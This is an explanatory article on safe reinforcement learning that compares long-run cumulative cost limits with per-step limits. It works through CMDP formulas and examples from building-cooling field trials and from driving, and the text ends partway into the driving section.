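# Cumulative and Instantaneous Safety Constraints: How to Choose Between a Limit on the Long-Run Total and a Limit on Every Step

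## What the two kinds of safety constraint require

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a reward, a number that measures how good the result was. Training adjusts the system's policy, the rule by which it picks an action in each situation, to collect as much reward as possible over the long run. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains that all such training involves a balance between exploration, which means trying new actions to gather information, and exploitation, which means using the best actions known so far.

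A plant controller can let the pressure in a vessel climb too high, and a robot arm can wreck its own motor. To prevent such harm, designers can place two kinds of safety constraint on the policy. A cumulative constraint limits the sum or average of the harm over time, so it tolerates temporary violations. An instantaneous constraint, also called a per-step or state-wise constraint, must hold at every step. *Policy Learning with Constraints in Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Halev and Liu, 2021) organizes its survey of the field around this division. It gives total energy consumption as an example of something to limit cumulatively and accidents as an example of something to rule out at each step.

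### Reward, cost and the constrained Markov decision process

The simplest way to discourage harm is to subtract it from the reward. But if a collision subtracts 100, the policy may still collide when the expected gain in other reward is more than 100, as Bista (2026) explains in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The usual remedy is to track harm separately from reward. At each step the system incurs a cost, a number that measures how unsafe the step was. The cost might be 1 whenever a drone enters forbidden airspace and 0 otherwise, or a physical reading such as speed or temperature.

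The standard model with this separate account is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A CMDP adds one or more costs and a limit for each. The task is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those that respect the limits.

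Under a cumulative limit, the best policy for a CMDP may have to choose between actions at random, a result that *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) recounts from Eitan Altman's 1999 book on CMDPs. Suppose a fast action has a cost of 2, a slow action has a cost of 0, and the average cost may not exceed 1. If the fast action earns more reward, the best policy chooses between them with equal probability at each step. Half its steps then have twice the permitted average cost, but the policy still meets the limit. A per-step limit of 1 would rule out the fast action.

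### Three formulas

Write $s_t$ for the state at step $t$, $a_t$ for the action, and $c(s_t,a_t)$ for the cost. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the expected value, which is the average over all the runs that the policy could produce, each weighted by its probability. A run is one sequence of steps from start to finish. The most common cumulative constraint limits a discounted sum:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,c(s_t,a_t)\right]\le d$$

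Here $d$ is the safety budget, the total cost the constraint allows. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives each later step less weight, so a late cost uses up less of the budget than an equal early one. The formula permits any pattern of costs whose weighted total stays within the budget.

The second cumulative form limits the long-run average, with every step weighted equally:

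$$\lim_{N\to\infty}\frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}c(s_t,a_t)\right]\le b$$

This permits bursts of high cost as long as calmer periods bring the average back to $b$. Over an infinite future, a disaster confined to the first thousand steps adds nothing to the average, because a finite sum divided by an ever larger $N$ shrinks to zero. Liu and colleagues instead average over a fixed number of steps $T$, so a burst does raise the average.

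The instantaneous constraint contains neither a sum nor an expectation:

$$c(s_t,a_t)\le w\quad\text{for every step } t$$

It permits no burst at all. It does permit a cost just below $w$ at every step for as long as the system runs, and nothing in it limits how much that adds up to. A per-step limit is therefore not automatically the stricter of the two. Ten steps at a cost of 0.9 satisfy a per-step limit of 1.0 and break a total budget of 5. *MDPO* (2026), which trains a policy under both kinds of constraint at once, accordingly draws the two sets of safe policies as regions that overlap only in part. One region sits inside the other when the per-step limit is low enough. A constant cost of $w$ has a discounted sum of $w/(1-\gamma)$, so with a discount factor of 0.9 a per-step limit of 1.0 guarantees a total of at most 10. (Going from a budget to per-step limits takes more work.)

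### Compensation and allowance

For example, a ten-step run with a limit of 1.0 on some reading might have readings of 0.5 on eight steps and 3.0 on the other two. The readings add up to 10.0, so their average is 1.0. The run meets the average constraint but violates the per-step constraint twice.

It passes because the eight safe steps offset the two bad ones. This compensation works only if staying below the limit on some steps allows exceeding it on others. The further below the limit the safe steps are, the more the bad ones can exceed it. If the safe steps were at 0.25, the two bad ones could be at 4.0 each and the average would still be 1.0.

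Defining the cost as only the excess over the limit removes the credit. A reading of 0.5 then has a cost of 0, and a reading of 3.0 has a cost of 2.0. The run now has an average cost of 0.4 per step, and extra caution on the quiet steps cannot lower it.

| Test applied to the ten readings | Measured value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average reading at most 1.0 | 1.0 | Pass |
| Every reading at most 1.0 | Two readings of 3.0 | Two failures |
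| Average excess at most 0 | 0.4 | Fail |
| Average excess at most 0.5 | 0.4 | Pass |

The last row shows an allowance. The run passes because the budget is above zero, and safe steps earned nothing towards it. Liu and colleagues mention an everyday case, the shared phone plan whose members may exceed their own portion a limited number of times. Both mechanisms tolerate violations, but they reward different behaviour. Under compensation a policy can buy a worse burst with better conduct elsewhere. An allowance over a fixed number of steps has a size that the designer chose in advance. (If the number of steps can vary, an average allowance has a leak, since a policy can dilute two violations by prolonging the run with idle steps.)

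Whether a cumulative constraint permits an allowance for violations or lets safe steps compensate for unsafe ones therefore depends on the cost function. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) assumes costs between 0 and 1 and notes that its theory relies on costs not being negative. If a cost of zero means "within the limit", this leaves room for an allowance but prevents compensation, because a safe step cannot reduce the total. If the cost is instead the raw reading rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, low readings can still compensate for readings above the limit. *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (2025), a study of repeated choices under constraints, prevents this by summing only the positive part of each violation, so that rounds within the limit cannot cancel rounds beyond it.

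Credit can also be so small that it hardly matters. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns a cost of $1-\delta/(T+1)$ to each unsafe state and $-\delta/(T+1)$ to each safe one, where $T+1$ is the number of steps in a run and $\delta$ is the tolerated risk. With 100 steps and a risk of 5%, each safe step adds a credit of 0.0005. A whole run of safe steps adds up to 0.05, far less than the 0.9995 cost of one unsafe step. If the expected undiscounted total may not exceed zero, the expected number of unsafe steps per run may not exceed 0.05, so at most one run in twenty can contain any. Every safe step adds the same credit, whatever its margin, so the credit is equivalent to a fixed allowance of 0.05 expected unsafe steps per run.

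### What the average runs over

Averaging over time can hide a short burst of harm in an otherwise calm run. An expected value also averages over runs, which can hide a rare disaster. Suppose that under one policy, one run in 100 has a cost of 500 and the others have none, while under another policy every run has a cost of 5. Both policies have a mean cost of 5, so both satisfy a budget of 5. *Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) notes that in CMDPs in general, the constraint aggregates over starting states and runs, so even the best policy can satisfy it while individual runs break the limit.

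A per-step limit can also average over runs. One of the seven formulations that Wachi and colleagues compare limits the expected cost at each step. If the cost at some step is 60 in one run out of 100 and 0.4 in the rest, the expected cost is 0.996, which satisfies a limit of 1.0. A strict instantaneous constraint must hold with probability 1.

Intermediate constraints suit people who care about rare, costly runs but cannot guarantee safety at every step. Liu and colleagues list a probabilistic constraint, which limits the chance that a run's total cost reaches some threshold. A rule that at most one run in 200 may reach a total of 100 would reject the policy with the rare cost of 500. Kushwaha and colleagues describe conditional value-at-risk, the average over only the worst cases. For the same policy, the average over the worst 1% of runs is 500, which shows the danger more clearly than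 the average over all runs.

In a system that answers users' requests, an average over requests can also hide serious harm to the few people who ask about one topic behind harmless answers to everyone else. An average over training episodes, the successive runs from which the system learns, can hide early damage behind later caution. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) proves limits on cumulative violation across episodes, but states that these limits do not make any single episode safe during learning. It also notes that episodes under the limit can cancel violations in the running total, leaving it at zero, while the sum without cancellation grows in proportion to the number of episodes. This happens if a learner alternates between a policy 0.5 over the limit and one 0.5 under it.

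### What discounting does to late violations

With a discount factor of 0.9, a violation at step 20 is weighted by $0.9^{20}$, or about 12% as much as the same violation at step 0. The order of the ten readings from before can therefore determine whether the run passes. A steady reading of 1.0 over ten steps has a discounted sum of about 6.5, so 6.5 is the natural budget. The run fails with a sum of about 8.0 if the two readings of 3.0 come at the start, but passes with about 5.3 if they come at the end.

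Discounting keeps the sum over an endless future finite and makes learning less noisy, but it gives less weight to the long term. Zhang and Ross (2021), in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, point out that whatever happens more than about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead has little effect on training. That is 10 steps for a discount factor of 0.9 and 100 steps for 0.99. They trained a simulated humanoid to run, once with a discount factor of 0.95 and once for the long-run average reward, and then tested each version in ten runs of up to 10,000 steps. The humanoid trained on the average finished every run, while the one trained with discounting always fell, in the median case after about 450 steps, although in its best run it had started out faster. This experiment discounted reward, but cost is discounted in the same way, so there is good reason to expect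 the same neglect of late harm.

The way people choose the discount factor makes this awkward for safety. Zhang and Ross found that 0.99 worked best for two of their simulated robots and 0.95 for the humanoid, and they note that practitioners usually tune the factor like any other setting. If the same factor then applies to the cost, a value chosen for smooth learning also determines how much a late injury counts. Wachi and colleagues give the cost its own discount factor, which would let people choose it separately. However, the convenient method of adding reward and weighted cost into a single sum works only when the two factors are equal.

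An undiscounted average avoids the bias towards early steps but still lets low values at some steps offset high values at others. In a further experiment, Zhang and Ross limited the average speed of their simulated robots to 2.0 for safety reasons. A robot that spends half its steps at 1.0 and half at 3.0 meets that limit.

### Hard and soft are a separate question

Cumulative and instantaneous constraints can each be hard or soft. A cumulative constraint limits a total, while an instantaneous one limits each single value. A policy must never break a hard constraint, whereas a soft constraint only discourages violations, usually with a penalty. Much of the literature conflates these two distinctions by pairing "soft" with cumulative constraints and "hard" with instantaneous ones. Li and colleagues, for instance, contrast a soft expected-cost constraint with hard, state-wise ones.

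| | Cumulative | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | Energy use on a trip may never exceed the battery's charge | The load on an aircraft may never exceed what its frame can bear |
| Soft | Going over a monthly energy target incurs a fee | Every step outside a comfortable temperature range adds a penalty |

Limits that apply at each step can be hard or soft, and *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) uses both kinds. An excessive load on the vehicle counts as a physical failure and ends the simulated flight at once. Six further limits, on altitude, speed and flight-path angle, define the normal operating range. The vehicle can recover from leaving that range, and the training handles such departures mainly through the reward. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark built on video-game scenes, lets researchers switch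 the same rule from soft to hard. In the soft version of one scene, the player can walk on lava but loses health. Under the hard setting, violations lead to penalties such as the end of the episode and the loss of all its rewards.

*Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives hard and soft versions of a per-step comfort limit for a heated building. Let $\ell_k$ be the electricity that the heat pump uses in step $k$, and let $c_k$ be the distance by which the room temperature lies outside the comfort range, which is zero inside it. The hard version minimises the expected sum of $\ell_k$ subject to $c_k=0$ at every step. The soft version instead minimises the expected sum of $\ell_k+w\,c_k$, where $w>0$. A soft controller will leave the comfort range whenever this saves more electricity than $w$ times the discomfort. A soft per-step limit therefore trades harm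 against benefit over the whole run, much as a cumulative constraint does, except that the designer sets the weight on each violation rather than a limit on the total.

A cumulative constraint can also be hard. Wachi and colleagues include a version in which the total cost of a run must stay within the budget with probability 1. This rules out the policy whose rare runs have a cost of 500, but it still allows a policy to use up the budget all at once.

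Papers use "hard" and "soft" inconsistently, so the formula is a better guide than the label to which constraint a paper means. *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* classifies the sum of positive violations under "soft constraints", while *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* calls the same kind of sum the "hard" violation. Some methods also fall between hard and soft. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) places methods on a continuum that includes hybrids, which enforce a limit strictly as long as some action satisfies it and apply a penalty when none does.

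### The Lagrange multiplier and the shield

*RECREG* (2026) divides safe reinforcement learning methods into two groups. The first builds safety into the learning objective, mainly with Lagrange multipliers. The second corrects the system's actions from outside, typically with a shield.

A Lagrange multiplier is a penalty weight on cost that is adjusted during training. Let $J_R$ be the policy's expected total reward, $J_C$ its expected total cost and $d$ the budget. Training looks for a policy that maximises $J_R-\lambda(J_C-d)$ and periodically updates the multiplier $\lambda$ by adding $\eta(J_C-d)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, while keeping $\lambda$ at or above zero. With a budget of 5 and a step size of 0.1, a measured cost of 8 raises the multiplier by 0.3, and a measured cost of 3 lowers it by 0.2. Kushwaha and colleagues compare the multiplier to a price, and Bista gives an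 example with a drone that provides network coverage. The drone can fly to a crowded spot, which brings 5.2 more reward and 1.4 more cost than expected, or hover, which brings 2.8 more reward and 0.2 more cost than expected. At a multiplier of 4, flying has a net value of −0.4 and hovering has one of 2.0. The policy can violate the limit while the multiplier is still rising, and a multiplier that reacts too strongly makes the policy needlessly conservative.

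Researchers also use multipliers for per-step limits, but steps below the limit can then offset steps above it without anyone noticing. In the version that Liu and colleagues describe, each step's reward is reduced by $\lambda$ times the difference between the cost and its limit. That difference is negative on a step below the limit, so the step earns a bonus. For the ten readings from earlier, the eight bonuses and two penalties add up to zero for any value of $\lambda$, so the run receives no net penalty despite breaking the per-step limit twice. Counting only the excess over the limit removes the bonus.

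A shield is a check at run time that replaces an unsafe action before the system carries it out. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as a rule that assigns a set of permitted actions to each state. If the policy's choice is in the set, the system carries it out. Otherwise, the system takes a permitted action, such as the one with the highest estimated value. Where actions are continuous quantities such as a steering angle, the check can substitute the nearest safe value. Shielding suits per-step limits because the check happens at every step, both during and after training. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* presents shielding as a way to prove that a system is safe, but the proof is only as reliable as the model it is based on. Liu and colleagues distinguish explicit constraints, which a program can calculate before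 acting, from implicit ones, such as a limit on delay in a computer network, where the system must first learn from data how its actions affect the delay. The check must also look far enough ahead, because a shield that inspects only the next step may let the system reach a safe state from which every available action leads to a violation.

### Where the total is the natural limit

For some quantities, the physical limit is on the total. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an electric car, which must use less energy before the next charging station than its battery holds. A per-step limit on power is unnecessary, because the car can use extra energy on a steep hill and make up for it by using less on flat stretches. The discounted formula would be wrong, because a kilowatt-hour drains the battery equally at the start and end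 of the trip. A limit on expected use would also be wrong. If consumption varied symmetrically around the mean, a car whose expected consumption exactly matched its charge would run flat on roughly half its trips. The limit must therefore apply to the undiscounted total on every trip.

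## Cooling large buildings, where temperatures change slowly

The best-known live trials of cooling placed most of their limits on individual readings, although cooling seems suited to a cumulative constraint. A building's temperature, like the charge in a car's battery, depends on a running total, in this case of heat, some of which leaks away. A few minutes of weak cooling therefore hardly change it. But a cooling plant also contains quantities that respond within minutes.

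Those trials grew out of work on data centres. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended more efficient cooling settings (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control*, 2018). A later version controlled the cooling itself. Google and DeepMind then worked with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems, to try reinforcement learning in two commercial facilities (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). These sites were harder to control than a data centre because demand for cooling rose and fell with the number of people inside and the controller had to manage several chillers at once.

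### The chiller plant and its constraints

Large buildings are usually cooled by cold water, which passes through coils, absorbs heat from the indoor air and returns warmer to the chiller plant. There, refrigeration machines called chillers move the heat into a second loop of water, and outdoor cooling towers release it by evaporation. A rule-based program normally selects which machines run and gives each one a target value, called a setpoint, such as the temperature of the water leaving a chiller.

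The learning controller, BCOOLER, took over these decisions and made them every five minutes. It used 50 sensor measurements to choose 12 values, including water temperatures, the flow through the condenser loop and the number of pumps running. Its reward was the negative of the energy the plant used in those five minutes.

The facility managers and engineers drew up 59 constraints on actions and 24 on observations. An action constraint might cap a chiller's setpoint at 42°F. The controller could check the setpoint before sending the command, so it never had to break such a limit. An observation constraint might require a temperature sensor to read no higher than 45°F over the coming minutes. Weather and occupancy also affect that reading, and the managers accepted small violations.

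The observation constraints applied to the maximum or minimum of a reading, so a cool quarter of an hour could not offset a warm one. They were instantaneous constraints with some tolerance for error, even though the building's temperature changed slowly.

Writing down the constraints took a lot of work. Managers could easily tell whether a given situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every unacceptable one in advance. Some combinations of limits left the controller with no permitted action. Others ruled out actions that the old program took routinely, and the team worked with Trane to relax them.

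### Predict, discard, choose

At each step, BCOOLER generated up to 100,000 candidate actions that satisfied the action constraints. Ten neural networks, trained from different random starting points, then predicted each candidate's effect on the plant's average power use over the next 15 minutes and on the maximum or minimum of each constrained reading in that period.

The controller next discarded every action that it expected to violate an observation constraint. To be cautious, it added a margin based on how much the ten networks disagreed. For an upper limit $u$, an action $a$ survived only if

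$$\mu_c(a)+\sigma_c(a)\le u$$

where $\mu_c(a)$ is the mean of the ten predictions and $\sigma_c(a)$ their standard deviation. With a limit of 45°F and a predicted peak of 44.6°F, an action would pass if the standard deviation was 0.3 and fail if it was 0.6. This filter resembles a shield, but it relies on predictions that the system learned from data.

BCOOLER usually picked the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use, again with a penalty for disagreement among the networks. In 5% of steps it explored instead, favouring actions that looked promising but uncertain. These actions also had to pass the filter, so they had to look safe. The team retrained the networks every day on the latest data. If no action passed the filter, or if a reading broke its limit by more than the tolerated amount, the plant went back to the rule-based program.

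Luo and colleagues chose this design because neither standard alternative had worked for them. A soft constraint needs a penalty weight, and they found it very hard to get specific values from the people who ran the buildings. People who run buildings are used to thinking in limits, whereas setting a weight means deciding how many kilowatt-hours the plant should use to avoid five minutes of water that is one degree too warm, and then making a similar decision for each of the other 23 readings.

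A hard constraint needs no exchange rate, but BCOOLER could not guarantee that future readings would satisfy one, because the weather might change or a crowd might arrive, and a month of operation produced only about 10,000 training examples. It could guarantee only that the readings would stay within their limits if its predictions were correct.

### Nine and thirteen per cent

One trial took place at a university, where the plant cooled several campus buildings. The other was in a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Each lasted three months, with BCOOLER and the rule-based program controlling the plant on alternate days. The team excluded the first two hours after every handover so that leftover heat or cold from one controller would not affect the other's results. They also compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and demand for cooling.

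BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. It saved the most in cool weather and at low demand. When the machines ran close to full capacity, the controller had fewer ways to save energy.

BCOOLER satisfied the observation constraints most of the time, at a rate comparable to that of the existing program. Both controllers violated some limits that were set too tight, until the team corrected those limits. The comparable rates make it unlikely that BCOOLER achieved its savings through many more violations than the managers already tolerated. However, the published rates are averages over a whole experiment, so they don't show whether there were many brief violations or one long one.

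### Minutes, hours and weeks in the same plant

The water flow rate through the plant adjusts to a new setpoint within about five minutes, after which the old setpoint has almost no effect. If the flow must stay above some minimum, extra flow an hour ago does not make up for a shortfall now, so the natural choice is a limit on every step.

Changing the number of running chillers has longer-lasting effects. To avoid wear from frequent switching, the plant could not turn chillers on and off more than once every two hours. The controller could shut one down only if the others could cope for the next two hours, but its predictions covered only 15 minutes. The team used hand-written rules for this decision.

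A third requirement, to balance the chillers' running time over several weeks, is truly cumulative. Suppose two chillers should each do half the work. Whenever only one is running, it does all the work, so a per-step limit on the split would make no sense. Time at rest fully compensates for time in use, so one chiller can run for three days without a break as long as the other catches up later. The balance depends on the order in which the chillers start, which can change only every few weeks. Luo and colleagues left that decision out of the live trials because its timescale was so different from that of the other decisions.

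### Why a slow system permits excursions

Let $x$ be the amount by which a quantity such as room temperature exceeds its normal level. Let $u$ be the excess input, for example heat that the cooling fails to remove, measured by the rise in $x$ that it would cause if it lasted forever. The simplest model of a sluggish response is a first-order system, in which $x$ moves towards $u$ at a speed proportional to the gap between them:

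$$\tau\frac{dx}{dt}=u-x$$

Here $\tau$ is the time constant, the time that the system takes to complete about 63% of its response to a lasting change. Suppose that $x$ starts at zero and that the input then has a constant excess $A$ for a duration $d$. The gap $A-x$ shrinks in proportion to its own size, so it decays exponentially, and the state reaches

$$x(d)=A\left(1-e^{-d/\tau}\right)$$

An excess of 10 that lasts 5 minutes raises the state by 0.8 if the time constant is 60 minutes, and by 9.9 if it is 1 minute. The slower system has barely begun to respond when the excess ends, by which time the faster one has responded almost fully.

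When $d$ is much shorter than $\tau$, the rise is approximately $Ad/\tau$. It then depends only on the product of size and duration, which is the total excess. With a time constant of 60 minutes, an excess of 50 for 1 minute raises the state by 0.83, almost the same as an excess of 10 for 5 minutes. Over short periods, then, a limit on the total protects a slow system about as well as a limit on its state would. (The same equation describes how transformers and power lines heat up.)

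In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) fitted a first-order model to the indoor temperature of a house in Indiana. Their values for insulation and heat capacity imply a time constant of about 4.5 hours. A 3-kilowatt heating shortfall would cool the house by about 0.1°C in 15 minutes and 1.4°C in five hours.

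Such estimates are uncertain. A second fit to the same house, using data from another winter, implies a time constant of only 2.6 hours. The shorter figure is the safer one to use when safety depends on temperatures changing slowly. Slow temperature change also delays recovery. With a time constant of 4.5 hours, a house 1.4°C too cold needs about three hours of normal heating to make up half the difference, unless the controller adds extra heat.

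### When a long-run average still fails

Even in a slow system, a policy can do harm by using up a long-run allowance all at once. Suppose the state may rise at most 2 above normal, and a designer tries to ensure this by limiting the average excess input over a day to 1. All three patterns below use exactly that allowance.

| Excess input over the day | Average | Peak of the state, time constant 60 minutes | Peak of the state, time constant 1 minute |
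|---|---|---|---|
| 1 all day | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 for 5 minutes in every 50 | 1 | 1.4 | 9.9 |
| 10 for 144 minutes in one block | 1 | 9.1 | 10.0 |

The slow system tolerates short bursts but not the single block, which is more than twice as long as its time constant. After the block ends, the state takes another hour and a half to fall back below 2.

A shorter averaging period solves much of the problem. Let $B$ be the most excess that the policy may accumulate in any period of length $W$, and suppose that calm minutes earn no credit. The worst pattern delivers the whole amount at once, at the end of each period. A state that starts at its normal level can then never exceed

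$$\frac{B}{\tau\left(1-e^{-W/\tau}\right)}$$

If the average excess may not exceed 1 over any 30 minutes, $B$ is 30, and a system with a time constant of 60 minutes peaks at no more than about 1.3. If the same average applies only over 24 hours, $B$ is 1,440 and the bound is 24. The block in the table peaks at 9.1, below this bound, because its input never exceeds 10. A limit on the long-run average can therefore be unsafe even for a slow system if the averaging period is long compared with the time constant.

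### Field trials since then

Field evidence is still scarce compared with the number of algorithms. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites a review by Wang and Hong in which only 11% of studies of reinforcement learning for buildings involved a real building. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds a similar gap for data centres. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that published savings are not always directly comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site could save.

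Even so, several trials in working buildings specified their temperature limits clearly enough to compare. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ran a learned policy in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China during 2024. Mulayim and colleagues tested two controllers in the Indiana house while people lived there, one using reinforcement learning and the other using model predictive control, which repeatedly plans ahead with a model of the building. *Disturbance-Adaptive Data-Driven Predictive Control* (2024) presents a predictive controller that limits how often the temperature in a campus building leaves its range. Shi and Jones (2026), in *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings*, instead limited a running total of discomfort in an occupied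 home.

| Trial | Limit | Energy saved | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre, Zhan and colleagues | Cold-aisle temperature at most 25°C at all times | 14–21% | None in over 2,000 hours |
| House, predictive control, Mulayim and colleagues | Average predicted discomfort below 10% | 18.1% | Average 9.9%, peak 24.7% |
| House, reinforcement learning, Mulayim and colleagues | No limit, only a weight on deviations from the preferred temperature | 20.9% | Average discomfort 13.5%, peak 29.2% |
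| Campus building, *Disturbance-Adaptive Data-Driven Predictive Control* | Outside the range 5% of the time on average | 20.5% | Average met the target |
| Occupied home, Shi and Jones | Budget for average size of violations | 31.9% in a separate simulation | Close to or below budget in three six-day tests |

Only the data centre had a limit that applied at every moment. Operators of production sites do not tolerate overheating in the cold aisles, the corridors from which servers draw in cool air. The data centre's operators first let the researchers control 4 of the 11 cooling units in one room, and extended this to all 11 only after the early tests had gone well.

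Zhan and colleagues nevertheless enforced the limit through penalties in the reward. For a sensor reading of $T$°C, the penalty is proportional to $\ln(1+e^{T-25})$, which equals 0.007 at 20°C, 0.31 at 24°C, 0.69 at the 25°C limit and 1.31 at 26°C. The penalty starts to grow before the temperature reaches the limit, while cooling far below the limit reduces the penalty very little further.

Zhan and colleagues had little trouble setting the weights. They scaled each part of the reward to have a similar average size in the historical data. On a small test system with 22 servers, multiplying the temperature weight by 5 or 10 caused no violations and changed energy use only slightly. Luo and colleagues had found such weights hard to set, probably because they had to choose penalties for 24 kinds of reading, while Zhan and colleagues penalised only two kinds of air temperature.

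A penalty still does not guarantee that the temperature stays within the limit. On the same test system, with a stricter limit of 22°C, two competing learning methods used less energy but exceeded the limit. The data centre's 2,000 hours without a violation are good evidence about that policy at that site. If violations occurred independently at a constant rate, this record would rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate above about one in 670 hours.

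### What an average hides from the people in the room

The predictive controller in the Indiana house measured discomfort as the predicted percentage of people who would feel too warm or too cold. Every 12 hours, it searched for the lowest weight on discomfort that would keep the predicted average below 10%. The average was 9.9%, but the worst hour reached 24.7%. This may be acceptable in a home, since discomfort passes once the room warms up.

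Part of the energy saving came from keeping the house cooler. The indoor temperature averaged 19.9°C under the ordinary thermostat, 19.1°C under predictive control and 18.3°C under reinforcement learning. When Mulayim and colleagues corrected for this, the savings fell to 11.3% for predictive control and 8.0% for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning had appeared to save more before the correction, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant before or after it. An energy saving therefore means little unless the violations that accompanied it are also reported.

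The occupants complained three times while the reinforcement learning controller was running. The first complaint came on the second day, when the house became cold before the controller had adapted. The other two came when the room was at 18°C, the temperature they had requested for that time of day. Neither a cumulative nor an instantaneous constraint on the measured temperature would have prevented those two.

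The campus controller has a different weakness. Its guarantee limits how often the temperature leaves the permitted range, but only in the long run. Five per cent of a year is about 18 days, which could be scattered hours or consecutive days. A room that is 0.1°C too cold also counts the same as one that is 5°C too cold.

### The price of the last violations

A designer could avoid these problems by demanding comfort at every step. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* measures how much extra energy this takes in a simulated 192-square-metre house in Brussels. It counts discomfort in kelvin-hours, the number of degrees Celsius outside the range multiplied by the number of hours. Strict predictive control used about 7% more energy than the soft version with the largest weight in the main comparison. For reinforcement learning, the difference was about 30%.

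No strict controller kept the temperature in range at every step. A test could start outside the range, and the house had no cooling. The learners had a discomfort budget of zero, and discomfort can never be negative, so the Lagrange multiplier could only rise. It reached its upper limit of 100 in every run, so the extra energy use depended partly on where the researchers had set that limit.

Each further reduction in discomfort took more energy than the last. At low weights, avoiding one kelvin-hour of discomfort took at most 0.003 kilowatt-hours per square metre, or about 0.6 kilowatt-hours for the whole house. Moving from the largest ordinary weight to the strict version raised this to about 13 kilowatt-hours for predictive control and 75 for one of the learners. Few residents would use that much energy to avoid being one degree too cold for an hour, though a data centre operator might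 well do so to protect the servers.

### A budget with a cap

Shi and Jones combine a cumulative budget with a limit on how far the controller may deliberately relax the temperature range. Let $\alpha$ be the discomfort allowed per step, in kelvin-hours, and let $v(t)$ be the discomfort that actually occurred at step $t$. The controller keeps an account $\eta$ and updates it at every step:

$$\eta(t)=\eta(t-1)+K_P\left(\alpha-v(t)\right)$$

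The constant $K_P$ sets how strongly the temperature range responds to the account's balance. A surplus lets the controller widen the range and save energy. Once the account is empty, the range shrinks to slightly narrower than the nominal range, which leaves a margin for forecast errors. Residents can choose $\alpha$ directly, whereas the effect of a penalty weight changes with the weather and the building.

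The smallest budget that Shi and Jones discuss is 0.005 kelvin-hours per 15-minute step. This allows an average violation of only 0.02°C, but it adds up to 175 kelvin-hours over a year. Without a cap, a controller could accumulate the unused budget and then leave the room 10°C too cold for more than 17 hours. Shi and Jones prevent this by limiting how far unused budget can widen the temperature range. For instance, if the limit is 1°C, a nominal range of 21–25°C can widen only to 20–26°C.

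The cap limits the depth of a planned violation more than its length. After a mild month with no violations, the account would hold 14.4 kelvin-hours, enough to keep the room one degree outside its range for up to about 15 hours. Forecast errors or a heat pump that is too weak can still push the temperature further outside its range, because the cap applies only to the controller's plan.

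## Driving in traffic, where one bad second can cause a crash

The damage from a collision depends on the car's speed and direction at the instant of impact, and careful driving before or afterwards does not reduce it. A room that is one degree too cold for an evening, by contrast, warms up again, and better control over the following days can make up for the discomfort.

Driving research nevertheless often uses a cumulative limit. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes a limit on expected discounted cost as the usual model for safe reinforcement learning, and *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), which presents a method for planning a car's path, limits the same quantity. Costs in these models are never negative, so safe driving can't cancel out the cost of a crash, but the limit can still permit some cost in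 total.

In *SafeRL-Kit*, a software toolkit for comparing safe driving methods, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) assign a cost of 1 to each unsafe step and aim for zero cost at every step. However, they set the cost limit at 0.1 for four of their five methods, with a discount factor of 0.99. If such a limit applies only to the expected discounted total from the start of a trip, a policy can crash on every trip and still meet it, as long as the crash comes at step 230 or later, when its discounted cost is below 0.1.

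### Unharmed but unable to stop

A limit on the present moment is not enough either, because a car cannot stop at once. With speed $v$ and maximum braking $a$, it needs a distance of

$$\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) with braking of 6 m/s² needs about 33 m to stop. If it is 30 m from a stationary obstacle and has no room to steer around it, then even under full braking it will hit the obstacle 2.3 seconds later at about 6 m/s. Until then, it still satisfies the rule that its distance from the obstacle must stay above zero.

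Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, distinguish the safe set from a policy's feasible set. The safe set contains every state that satisfies the constraints now. A policy's feasible set contains every state from which that policy will keep the system in the safe set forever, with probability 1. At 30 m, the car is in the safe set but outside the feasible set of every policy.

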